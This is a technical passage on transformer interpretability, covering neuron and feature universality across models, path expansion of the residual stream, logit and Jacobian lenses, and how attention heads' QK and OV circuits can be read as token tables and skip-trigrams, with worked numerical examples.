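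Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2 model, or just over 1%, passed the 0.5 threshold for recurring across models trained from different random seeds. In the small version of GPT-2, about 4% did. The threshold is arbitrary, and the method misses features that are spread over several neurons. Even so, individual neurons clearly don't recur reliably when little besides the seed changes.

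The neurons that recurred were usually easy to interpret. Some respond to a single word, some to the previous token, and some to a position in the text. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds to the letter itself and, less strongly, to tokens beginning with it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages. Removing universal neurons significantly increased the models' loss.

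Gurnee and colleagues found much more agreement when they looked at what neurons do to the output. From about halfway through the models, neurons that raise the logits of a related group of tokens, such as years, become more common. Near the end, the number of neurons that lower the logits of such groups rises sharply. This held for all five seeds, and the results were largely the same in five models from another family, Pythia, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The arrangement recurs even though most individual neurons have no close counterpart, as weak universality would predict. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) similarly found striking agreement in the large-scale structure of four models trained from different seeds, along with some differences that it did not explain.

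Comparing learned features avoids relying on single neurons, but the result then depends on the method used to find the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoders' random seeds. With about 131,000 features in each, only 30% were shared across seeds. If features can differ this much between autoencoders trained on the same model, a failure to match features between two models is weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

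In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one set of features for four language models with about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3). The shared set explained 96.6% as much variance as separate autoencoders trained for each model. Feature activations computed from one model could also reconstruct much of another model's activations. However, the training rewarded this kind of sharing. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues claim only that these four models can share a set of features, not that each would have produced the same set independently.

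*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) looked for features that differ between models. A crosscoder is a network that learns one set of features for several models. The standard version tends to favour shared features, so the researchers reserved some for each model. They found a feature in Qwen, but not in Llama, that controls censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and one found only in Llama that controls narratives of American exceptionalism.

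Matching features may also point in different directions in different models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) studies small transformers and Pythia-70m, and argues that models trained from different seeds learn the same features up to a rotation. This is plausible because the vector to which transformer layers add their results has no natural axes. If it's right, researchers have to find the rotation before they can look up a direction from one model in another, and comparing raw weights will make the models look more different than comparing aligned activations.

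None of these feature comparisons shows that the circuits match. Even within one model, the circuit for a task can be hard to identify. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for a circuit for each of several variants of the same task, such as completing a sentence with the right person's name. A circuit found on one variant often failed to reproduce the model's behaviour on another. Two models may therefore appear to use different circuits only because researchers tested them on different examples. Some components do recur widely, though. The best known are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences.

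### A similar feature in mice

*Zoom In* proposed a more ambitious test of universality, which was to use artificial networks to predict a feature that biologists had not yet found in brains. A correct prediction would be very strong evidence for universality, and some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found something similar without looking for it. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons, and trained an artificial network to predict the responses. For each neuron, they generated 20 images that were as different from each other as possible but should all produce at least 85% of its strongest predicted response. When they showed such images to the mice, the real neurons reached about 75%.

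For many neurons, one part of the images always contained the same pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a particular texture. In about three-quarters of neurons, the part with the variable texture had finer detail. Ding and colleagues also tested the predictive network on artificial images made of striped regions. Almost all the modelled neurons responded most strongly to an image with a boundary, and for 39% of them the two sides differed only in how fine the stripes were. The researchers say this property "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors.

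The recordings confirm the two-part structure, but the results on fine detail and boundaries come largely from the predictive network. The study is good evidence for a similar feature in a very different system, but it doesn't show that mice compute the feature the way InceptionV1 does.

### The version that survives

The tests support the weak version of universality. Barez and colleagues agree, citing attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models, tasks and scales. They define the strong version slightly differently, as the claim that internal representations converge on a shared form, and leave open how far it holds. The answer depends partly on whether representations that differ only by a rotation count as the same. But the stricter claim, that similarly trained models contain the same features and circuits, fails in the small networks that Chughtai and colleagues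 studied.

If only the weak version holds, even a complete account of one model may not apply to another, but it could still tell researchers what to look for. Chughtai and colleagues think something like the "periodic table" of features imagined in *Zoom In* may be possible. For their task, the mathematical list of representations serves as that table. It shows which representations a network could learn, but researchers must still inspect each network to find out which ones it did learn.

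## The transformer as a sum of paths

Researchers could read the weights of the curve circuit because they knew what the neurons at both ends responded to. In a transformer, only the input tokens and the output logits have an obvious meaning. Elhage and colleagues therefore rewrote the model's calculation as a sum of paths, each running from the input tokens to the logits. Multiplying the weights along a path gives one table whose rows and columns are tokens.

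### The residual stream

Elhage and colleagues call the vector to which a transformer's layers add their outputs the residual stream. If $x_0$ is the embedding and $f_1, f_2, \dots$ are the layers, the stream after $n$ layers is

$$x_n = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_{n-1}).$$

The formula leaves out the streams at earlier positions, which an attention layer also uses. A layer multiplies the stream by a matrix of input weights, does its own calculation, multiplies the result by a matrix of output weights, and adds the product to the stream. Nothing else changes the stream, so whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

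The stream can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour. For the behaviour to stay exactly the same, the same rotation must apply to the embedding, every layer and the unembedding (*ARO*, 2026). Suppose a stream with two dimensions is (3, 1) and a neuron has input weights (2, 1), so its total is 2·3 + 1·1 = 7. Rotating both by 90 degrees turns the stream into (−1, 3) and the weights into (−1, 2), and the total is still 1 + 6 = 7. The stream therefore has no natural axes, which Elhage and colleagues call a "privileged basis".

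Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested whether the residual stream's axes are arbitrary, using language models with about 200 million parameters. Rotating all the matrices of a trained model changed its loss much less than training from a different random seed would. But in a typical layer of the standard model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, whereas a stream with arbitrary axes should spread a large feature over many coordinates.

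The researchers ruled out normalization as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding errors. They provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, a common training algorithm that depends on the choice of axes because it scales each weight's update separately. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) supports this explanation with a small matrix-fitting task. Rotating the axes changed the matrix that Adam found by about a third of its size, but made practically no difference to ordinary gradient descent. Training can therefore produce special coordinates even though the transformer's algebra doesn't require them.

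### Virtual weights and scarce space

Since the stream only adds things up, researchers can calculate how strongly one layer's output affects a later layer's input. They multiply the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights:

$$W_{\text{virtual}} = W_I^{2} W_O^{1}$$

For example, an earlier neuron might have output weights (2, −1) and a later neuron input weights (1, 3). Their virtual weight is 1·2 + 3·(−1) = −1, so each unit of activation in the earlier neuron lowers the later neuron's total by 1. The model doesn't store this weight, but the effect is the same as if it connected the two neurons. The calculation works for any two layers, however many lie between them, but it covers only the direct effect. Virtual weights also stay the same after a rotation, so they avoid the problem of arbitrary axes.

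Another reason Elhage and colleagues preferred virtual weights to the stream itself is that the stream is crowded. An MLP layer typically has four neurons for every dimension of the stream, so halfway through a 50-layer model, there are 100 earlier neurons and 100 later ones for every dimension. The earlier neurons can only affect the later ones through the stream, so its contents probably overlap in superposition. Virtual weights are affected too, since some may be side effects of this overlap that are useless or even harmful to the model.

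An attention head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily use separate parts of the stream. The embedding and unembedding also mostly use a small fraction of the dimensions. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components free up space in the stream. Certain neurons have output weights pointing almost opposite to their input weights, so they may subtract the information that activates them.

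### Heads as separate terms

The standard description of an attention layer makes its heads look entangled. The layer stacks the result vectors of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies that by a single output matrix. Splitting the matrix into one block per head shows that the heads are independent:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1} & W_O^{2} & \cdots \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ r^{2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1} r^{1} + W_O^{2} r^{2} + \cdots$$

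If two heads produce the single numbers 3 and 5, and the output matrix is (2, −1), stacking the numbers and multiplying by the matrix gives 2·3 − 1·5 = 1. Calculated separately, the heads add 6 and −5 to the residual stream, which also totals 1. Engineers prefer the stacked version because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones. The sum is more useful for interpretation because each head has its own term.

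### A model with no layers

The simplest case is a transformer without any layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. With $W_E$ for the embedding and $W_U$ for the unembedding, the whole model is

$$T = W_U W_E.$$

This model predicts the next token from the current token alone, so the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token. Suppose "Obama" follows "Barack" 90% of the time in the training text and another token follows "Barack" 1% of the time. The ideal logits are the logarithms of these frequencies, about −0.11 and −4.61, because softmax turns them back into 90% and 1%. Training pushes $W_U W_E$ towards a table of such logarithms.

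The direct path from embedding to unembedding can only approximate a full table of bigram statistics. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, but the embedding and unembedding matrices together have only about 77 million weights when the residual stream has 768 dimensions, the usual size in the paper's models. Despite its name, the unembedding should not simply reverse the embedding, because the direct path would then predict that every token repeats itself.

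The product $W_U W_E$ appears in every larger transformer as the direct path, which goes from the embedding to the unembedding without passing through any layer. In these models it doesn't have to match the bigram statistics exactly, because the rest of the model predicts some of them. Elhage and colleagues found that it often represents word pairs that no general rule of grammar would predict, such as "Barack" and "Obama".

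### Expanding one layer and then two

A head's attention pattern $A^h$ is a matrix of the fractions of attention that each position gives to the others, and its OV matrix $W_{OV}^h$ maps the vector the head reads from a position to the vector it adds to the residual stream. The notation $A \otimes W$ means applying $A$ across positions and $W$ to each vector. Two such operations compose by multiplying their parts separately, so $(A \otimes W)(B \otimes V) = AB \otimes WV$.

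With $\text{Id}$ for an operation that leaves its input unchanged, a model with one attention layer is a product of three factors:

$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\text{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big).$$

This step, called path expansion, turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per path. The first term is the direct path, and each other term is the path through one head. Suppose a head has an attention weight of 0.7 on an earlier token "Paris", and its table $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ has an entry of 4 from "Paris" to "French". The head then adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 to the logit for "French". If the direct path adds 1 and no other head contributes, the logit is 3.8.

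The expansion treats the attention patterns as fixed, although they depend nonlinearly on the tokens. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining that the model is run twice on the same text, first to record the patterns and then with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

A second attention layer adds another bracket to the product. With 12 heads in each layer, each bracket contains 13 terms (the identity and 12 heads), so the expansion has 13 × 13 = 169 paths:

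| Path | Number | Table from input tokens to logits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | $W_U W_E$ |
| Through one head | 24 | $W_U W_{OV}^{h} W_E$ |
| Through a head in each layer | 144 | $W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E$ |

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) had already derived this structure in *Attention is not all you need*, while studying why transformers need residual connections. Their general formula gives a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads $\binom{L}{l} H^l$ paths through exactly $l$ heads. Even without MLP layers, a model with 96 layers of 12 heads would have $13^{96}$ paths in total, or about $10^{107}$, which is too many for anyone to read. Path expansion is practical for a deep model only if a small share of the paths accounts for most of the model's output.

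Some evidence from small models supports this. Dong and colleagues trained six-layer networks to memorize random labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a set, and then calculated the output using only paths of one length at a time. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. Elhage and colleagues removed the contribution of all head pairs from a two-layer language model and found that its loss hardly changed, although they thought pairs might matter more in larger models.

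A first-layer head can also affect where a second-layer head attends. The 169 terms leave this out because they hold the attention patterns fixed, so they don't capture all the interaction between heads in different layers.

### What the simplifications cost

The expansion above ignores biases, layer normalization and MLP layers. Leaving out biases loses almost no generality, because giving the stream an extra coordinate that always equals 1 turns each bias into an ordinary weight. Dong and colleagues also show that in an attention-only network, all the biases combine into a single added term.

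Layer normalization is harder to fit into the sum of paths. Before each layer, it subtracts the average of the stream's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and bias. Everything except the division is a fixed operation that researchers can fold into the neighbouring weights. The division multiplies the stream by a number that changes with the input, so each path through that layer gets an extra factor. This makes it hard to compare the importance of paths that go through different layers. The factor also depends on the whole stream, so removing one path slightly rescales the others.

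Omitting MLP layers is the most limiting simplification. In a stream with $d$ dimensions, an attention layer typically has four $d \times d$ matrices, or $4d^2$ weights. An MLP layer with $4d$ neurons has $4d^2$ input weights and $4d^2$ output weights, or $8d^2$ in total, so MLP layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters. Elhage and colleagues think their method can explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads interact with MLP layers.

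Path expansion stops at an MLP neuron because the neuron's activation function is not linear. Suppose the direct path contributes 3 to a ReLU neuron's input and an attention head contributes −2. The total input is 1, so the neuron outputs 1. Applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3, so treating the paths one at a time does not split the output correctly. The models in question use GeLU, a smoother function with the same problem.

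The algebra still works for a neuron's inputs and outputs. In a one-layer model, multiplying a neuron's input weights by $W_E$ shows which tokens excite it directly, and a similar product for each head shows which tokens excite the neuron when that head attends to them. For a neuron in the last MLP layer, multiplying $W_U$ by its output weights shows how it changes the logits. But Elhage and colleagues had little success understanding the neurons themselves. The main exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

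*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extended path expansion to complete language models by approximating the nonlinear parts with polynomials. A model with $L$ attention and MLP blocks then splits into $2^L$ paths plus a remainder. The remainder does not necessarily shrink as the polynomials become more detailed, so researchers have to measure how well the paths match the model in each case. On 100 sentences, the logits from some of these expansions pointed in nearly the same direction as those of the original GPT models.

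Chen and colleagues also read bigrams from the direct path of the language model OLMo-7B at different stages of training. Early on, the strongest pairs were nonsense, such as "ICUirling". Sensible pairs like "at least" later replaced them, and the top ten settled after about 200,000 of the 555,000 training steps. Their evidence on individual heads is weaker. Removing a head that seemed to continue phrases such as "into account" lowered the relevant logit by only 0.0001.

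*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* avoids the problem with normalization by training a one-layer transformer without any. The model's logits are exactly the sum of a direct path, an attention path and an MLP path. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", the highest-scoring token is " Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. "E" has the highest total because it scores fairly highly on all three. A path's highest-scoring token can therefore be a poor guide to what the path contributes to the final prediction.

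To look inside the MLP path, the researchers replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder (a second network trained to reproduce the layer's output through a few learned features) and tracked its errors. Writing out all the virtual weights made each weight easier to interpret, but it turned a model with 2.9 million parameters into one with about 331 million.

### Reading the stream instead

The logit lens relies on the same additive structure but is applied to the stream itself. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) applied GPT-2's final unembedding to the stream in the middle of the model, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. This gives a provisional prediction at each layer. In the early layers, the prediction is often nonsense or a word of roughly the right kind, and it gradually approaches the final output. For the text "model with 175", where the correct next word was "billion",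 the provisional prediction was "million" at one point, but the final output was a comma.

In the two-layer model above, applying the logit lens after the first layer gives the sum of 13 of the 169 paths: the direct path and the 12 first-layer heads. The lens doesn't show how much each path contributed to that sum. A logit of 4 for "Obama" could come entirely from the direct path, or from a direct path of 1 and two heads that add 5 and −2. Elhage and colleagues wanted to distinguish these cases, so they traced the contributions to the stream instead of decoding the total.

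The logit lens also assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end. nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same thing, which would make the lens useless. Residual connections make this less likely but don't prevent it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that even where it seems to work, features may be represented differently from layer to layer.

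*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a critical note on the framework, argues that the architecture gives no reason to trust the logit lens. The stream is a sum of the layers' outputs, but changing it at one layer changes what every later layer adds, in ways that are not linear. Methods like the logit lens therefore need experimental support. This is a fair criticism of arguments that infer linear effects from the stream being a sum. It has less force against the expansion of an attention-only model, where every remaining step is linear once the attention patterns and normalization factors are fixed.

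A newer method, the Jacobian lens, measures the effect of later layers, which the logit lens ignores. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic calculated how a small change to the stream at a given layer would change the final stream, at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix $J$ for the layer, and applied $J$ to the stream before unembedding it. The logit lens is the special case in which $J$ is the identity matrix.

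The correction makes some earlier layers readable, but the results are still mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Barez and colleagues add that the Jacobian lens, like the older lenses, mainly works with single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to write is harder to detect.

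## What a single attention head does

In the path expansion, each attention head contributes one term, $A^h \otimes W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$. A head computes its attention pattern $A^h$ with different weights from those in the rest of the term, so researchers can study which tokens the head attends to separately from what information it moves.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

A head has four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, turn the residual stream vector $x_i$ at a position into three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The fourth, $W_O$, turns a short vector back into one with as many dimensions as the residual stream. In most of the models Elhage and colleagues studied, the short vectors have 64 dimensions.

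The head gets its attention scores by multiplying the query at the current position with the key at each position it can attend to, and softmax turns the scores into the pattern $A$. The head then does three things:

1. It computes a value for each position, $v_i = W_V x_i$.
2. It mixes the values according to the pattern, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
3. It converts the mixture into its output, $h(x)_i = W_O r_i$.

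$W_V$ and $W_O$ act on one vector at a time, and $A$ only mixes positions. In the notation of the path expansion, the three steps therefore collapse into one:

$$h(x) = (\text{Id} \otimes W_O)(A \otimes \text{Id})(\text{Id} \otimes W_V)\,x = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\,x$$

The pattern also has a one-step formula, if $x$ is a matrix with one column per position:

$$A = \text{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K x)$$

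Real models also divide the scores by a constant and exclude later positions.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the head's queries, keys and values have only one. The stream is (2, 1) at the first position and (1, 0) at the second. With $W_Q$ = (1.1, 0) and $W_K$ = (0, 1), the query at the second position is 1.1 and the two keys are 1 and 0. The scores are 1.1 and 0, so the second position gives 75% of its attention to the first and 25% to itself. With $W_V$ = (1, 2), the values are 4 and 1, and their weighted average is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25. If $W_O$ has the entries 3 and −1, the head adds (9.75, −3.25) to the stream at the second position. Changing $W_O$ or $W_V$ would change what the head adds but not where it attends.

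Queries, keys and values don't appear in either of the one-step formulas. They are partly arbitrary, because doubling every query and halving every key gives the same scores. Only the products of the weight matrices affect a head's output, so Elhage and colleagues describe a head by two matrices, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Engineers keep the four original matrices because computing with the products would be very inefficient.

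### Tables of tokens

$W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ still act on the stream, whose axes have no obvious meaning. In a model with one attention layer, the stream that a head reads is just the token embeddings, so the embedding and unembedding can turn both matrices into tables of tokens:

| Circuit | Table | Meaning of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| QK | $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$ | How strongly one token attracts attention from another |
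| OV | $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ | How much attending to a token changes the logit of a possible next token |

Like a full bigram table, each table has 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The entries can't all vary independently, because everything a head moves passes through 64 numbers. Each table therefore has a rank of at most 64, meaning it is the product of a 50,000 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 50,000 matrix. Researchers work with these two matrices, which contain 6.4 million numbers in total, instead of writing out the full table. The head's own $W_O$ and $W_V$ have fewer than 100,000 weights.

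The tables leave out position. Elhage and colleagues' models add positional information to the queries and keys, and a few heads in the one-layer models attend mainly by position. One of these heads attends to either the current token or the previous one, whatever those tokens are.

### Freezing the attention pattern

The path expansion holds attention patterns fixed, which makes the logits linear in the tokens. The destination token then affects a head's output only through the attention weights. If two positions attend equally to "keep", that token makes the same contribution to the head's output at both.

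In an example with invented numbers, a text contains "keep" and ends in "in". A head gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.5, and the OV entry from "keep" to "mind" is 4, so the head adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the logit for "mind". If "keep" is replaced with "bear", whose OV entry for "mind" is 6, and the attention pattern is frozen, the contribution rises to 0.5 × 6 = 3. In a normal run, the new token also has a new attention score. If its weight is only 0.3, the contribution falls to 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, and the other tokens share the 0.2 difference in weight. The frozen calculation correctly divides up the logit for the original text, but it does not predict what happens when the text changes.

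### Skip-trigrams

The QK and OV tables both have an entry for the token the head attends to, so Elhage and colleagues read them together. They call the result a skip-trigram, which consists of a source token somewhere earlier in the text, the current (destination) token, and a possible next token whose logit the head changes. In the example, these are "keep", "in" and "mind". On this reading, a one-layer model is a table of bigrams, from the direct path, plus one set of skip-trigrams for each head.

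Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying. In their OV tables, a token raises its own logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. In their QK tables, a destination token attends mostly to tokens that could plausibly come next. The model can therefore repeat an earlier word where it fits, but it cannot take into account how the text used that word before.

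Some skip-trigrams are harder to recognize. For example, "Israel" followed later by "K" raises the logit for "nes" because the Israeli parliament is the Knesset. Others depend on how the model splits text into tokens. " Ralph" with a leading space is a single token, but "Ralph" without one, such as after an opening quotation mark, is split into "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialize in such cases, attending from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and raising the logit for "alph".

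A head cannot choose all its skip-trigrams freely. Its effect is a product of two factors,

$$f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, c),$$

where $a$ is the source, $b$ the destination and $c$ the next token. The first factor comes from attention and the second from the OV table, so no part of the head depends on the destination and the next token together. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". To continue the invented example, suppose that "in" gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.5 and "at" gives it 0.4. The OV entries from "keep" are 4 for "mind" and 3 for "bay". The head then makes these changes:

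| Current token | Logit for "mind" | Logit for "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" (attention 0.5) | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| "at" (attention 0.4) | +1.6 | +1.2 |

The head must also raise "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Changing the attention weights would scale a whole row up or down, but the increase for "mind" would stay 4/3 of the increase for "bay". The direct path can lower "bay" after "in", but it does so whether or not "keep" came earlier. Two heads could solve the problem if one attended to "keep" only from "in" and raised "mind", and the other attended to it only from "at" and raised "bay".

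Elhage and colleagues call such side effects bugs, and often found them in the weights. They think the tradeoff is probably good for the model overall, but they didn't measure how much the bugs add to its loss. The bugs are a modest result, but they show that reading a model's weights can explain a mistake that looks senseless from its outputs alone.

### Competition for attention

Skip-trigrams only partly describe a one-layer model. Attention weights sum to 1, so when one token gets more attention, the others get less. The effect of a source token therefore depends on the rest of the text, a point Elhage and colleagues acknowledge only in a footnote.

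This competition lets a one-layer model do things that no sum of skip-trigrams can. For example, suppose a language has only four sentences: "if wet: umbrella", "if dry: hat", "unless wet: hat" and "unless dry: umbrella". The model has to predict the last word. If each earlier word added a fixed amount to the logit for "umbrella" minus the logit for "hat", the total would have to be positive for "if wet" and "unless dry", and negative for "if dry" and "unless wet". But the first two totals contain the same four amounts as the other two, so both pairs have the same sum, which can't be both positive and negative.

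Two attention heads can solve the task. If the sentence contains "unless", the first head attends from the colon almost entirely to that word, and its OV table gives "unless" no effect on the output. Otherwise the head attends to "wet" or "dry", and raises the logit of "umbrella" for "wet" and "hat" for "dry". The second head attends to "if" in the same way, also with no effect, and in sentences with "unless" it raises "hat" for "wet" and "umbrella" for "dry". A reader who goes through the tables one skip-trigram at a time will find one rule that "wet" predicts "umbrella" and another that it predicts "hat", and will have to compare attention scores to see when each applies.

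Trained models also use competition. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extended skip-trigrams from tokens to the features learned by sparse autoencoders. They trained an autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and tried to predict when each output feature would be active. Around 100 skip-trigram rules described a majority of the features well. For example, one feature in the first layer responds to "then" after an earlier "If". The test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate a feature's strongest examples from examples where it was inactive. The rules worked less well in later layers.

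As early as the first layer, over a quarter of features also needed what Friedman and colleagues call absence rules. For example, one feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://", but the token "twitter" draws attention away and suppresses the feature. To check such rules, they put a distracting token in front of texts that activated a feature, and the activation fell further with each copy they added. They also found a few features that depend on how often a word such as "games" has appeared. Skip-trigrams are a useful first approximation for many heads, but a list of them will miss conditions that turn a rule off.

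### Testing for copying

The OV table $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$ is too large to read in full, so Elhage and colleagues used its eigenvalues to test whether a head copies. An eigenvector of $M$ is a vector $v$ that $M$ only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, and the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Here $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination.

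For a vocabulary of two tokens, a copying table might be

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

where each column shows the effect of attending to one token. Each token raises its own logit by 2 and the other's by 1. The eigenvectors are (1, 1), with an eigenvalue of 3, and (1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 1. If the diagonal entries were 0 and the others 3, each token would predict only the other one, and the eigenvalues would be 3 and −3. In a real table, an eigenvector with entries of both signs might separate singular words from plural ones, and a positive eigenvalue would mean that each group raises its own logits and lowers those of the other group.

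A random matrix should have as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones. The OV tables looked like this before training. After training, many heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant extent. Inspecting the tables directly led to the same conclusion. The test takes little compute because the tables have low rank. $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so those of the full table can be computed from a 64 × 64 matrix.

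Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token. Consider the table

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

A matrix for two tokens can have eigenvalues 1 and 2 even though attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 3. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal, which holds each token's effect on its own logit, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues therefore also looked at the diagonal, whose entries were mostly positive, and suggested counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's.

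It is also unclear what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, some heads copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. These heads do seem to copy something, though not an exact token. The OV table also doesn't show where a head attends, so a head with a perfect copying table copies little if it rarely attends to anything worth repeating.

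### In what sense the model is understood

Elhage and colleagues asked whether they fully understood one-layer models. They compared their understanding to that of someone who looks at the weights of a giant linear regression, or who knows what it means to query a large database. Each entry has a meaning, and there is "no longer any algorithmic mystery" about how the model combines them. But without a good summary, the model contains far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

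The comparison with a regression is exact only while the attention pattern is frozen. In a regression, the contribution of one variable doesn't depend on the others, but in a normal run of the model, source tokens compete for attention. One can keep skip-trigrams as the basic units and add a rule for how they compete, but then the meaning of a single QK entry depends on the other entries in the same calculation.

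Elhage and colleagues point out two further problems with reading individual entries. QK entries aren't comparable between destination tokens, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. For example, scores of 12, 11 and 10 produce the same pattern as 2, 1 and 0, so a large entry does not necessarily mean a lot of attention. An entry may also be zero only because another head already does the same job, a problem that also occurs in regressions with correlated variables.

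Which entries matter also depends on the text. A table of all token pairs includes many that never occur together, and others that occur only where a stronger competing pair is usually present. Omitting these could give a shorter description of the model's usual behavior, but it might fail on unusual text. The full tables avoid that risk but are too large to survey.

### Attention weights as explanations

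Before this work, researchers often used attention patterns as a guide to which words a model relied on. Critics objected that a high attention weight does not show that a token was important for the output. Elhage and colleagues replied that, at least in attention-only models, their framework shows when this reading is right and how it can go wrong.

When a head acts in isolation, its attention pattern shows which tokens it takes information from, and the OV table shows what effect each token has. Attention weights alone can still be misleading, because heads often attend to a default token with a small value vector when no other token is relevant. If a head gives 90% of its attention to a token whose value vector has length 0.1 and 10% to one whose value vector has length 5, the first contributes only 0.09 to the mixture and the second contributes 0.5. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiplied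 attention weights by the length of the value vector when they displayed patterns.

In a model with several layers, an earlier head can change a later head's queries, keys or values. Suppose a first-layer head moves information about "river" to the position of "bank". A second-layer head that attends to "bank" may be using that information, but its attention pattern shows only "bank". Much of the criticism therefore still applies to deeper models, where following a head's attention back to the original words requires knowing what earlier layers wrote at each position.

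*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares the two halves of a head. The researchers transferred only the attention pattern or only the OV output of selected heads from one version of a prompt to another, and measured how well each transfer reproduced the difference between the versions. In one setting, the match was 0.88 for the OV output and 0.35 for the attention pattern. The OV output also matched better in two other settings, while in a fourth both transfers had substantial effects. Someone who looked only at attention patterns would have missed much of what changed in many of these heads.

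### The same reading in larger models

In larger models, most heads read a stream that already contains the output of earlier layers, so a table built from the embeddings might describe them poorly. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tested such OV tables in six models, the largest being Llama-3.1 70B. They chose 20 relations, such as country to capital, and measured how often a head's table ranked the right answer, such as "Paris" for "France", near the top.

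They then ran the models and checked whether the heads' outputs agreed with the tables. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations when each head attended only to the word in question. The correlation often stayed high with normal attention, but for the relation between a word and its last letter it fell from 0.67 to 0.36, so some heads do something different in context.

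Elhelo and Geva got stronger evidence by removing heads. Pythia 12B's accuracy at naming capitals fell from 97% to zero when they removed the heads whose tables encoded the relation, but only to 95% when they removed the same number of random heads. Accuracy on other tasks hardly changed. Removing the heads for copying had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 100% to 68%. The tables also identified heads in GPT-2 small that earlier studies of particular circuits had not reported. The tables were less informative in early layers, where heads may compute things that single tokens can't express.

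The QK side is harder to interpret in current models. Many use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so a single matrix $W_{QK}$ no longer gives the attention score. Bias terms cause a similar problem. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) shows that, under mild conditions, researchers can still construct one matrix per head that gives the correct scores.

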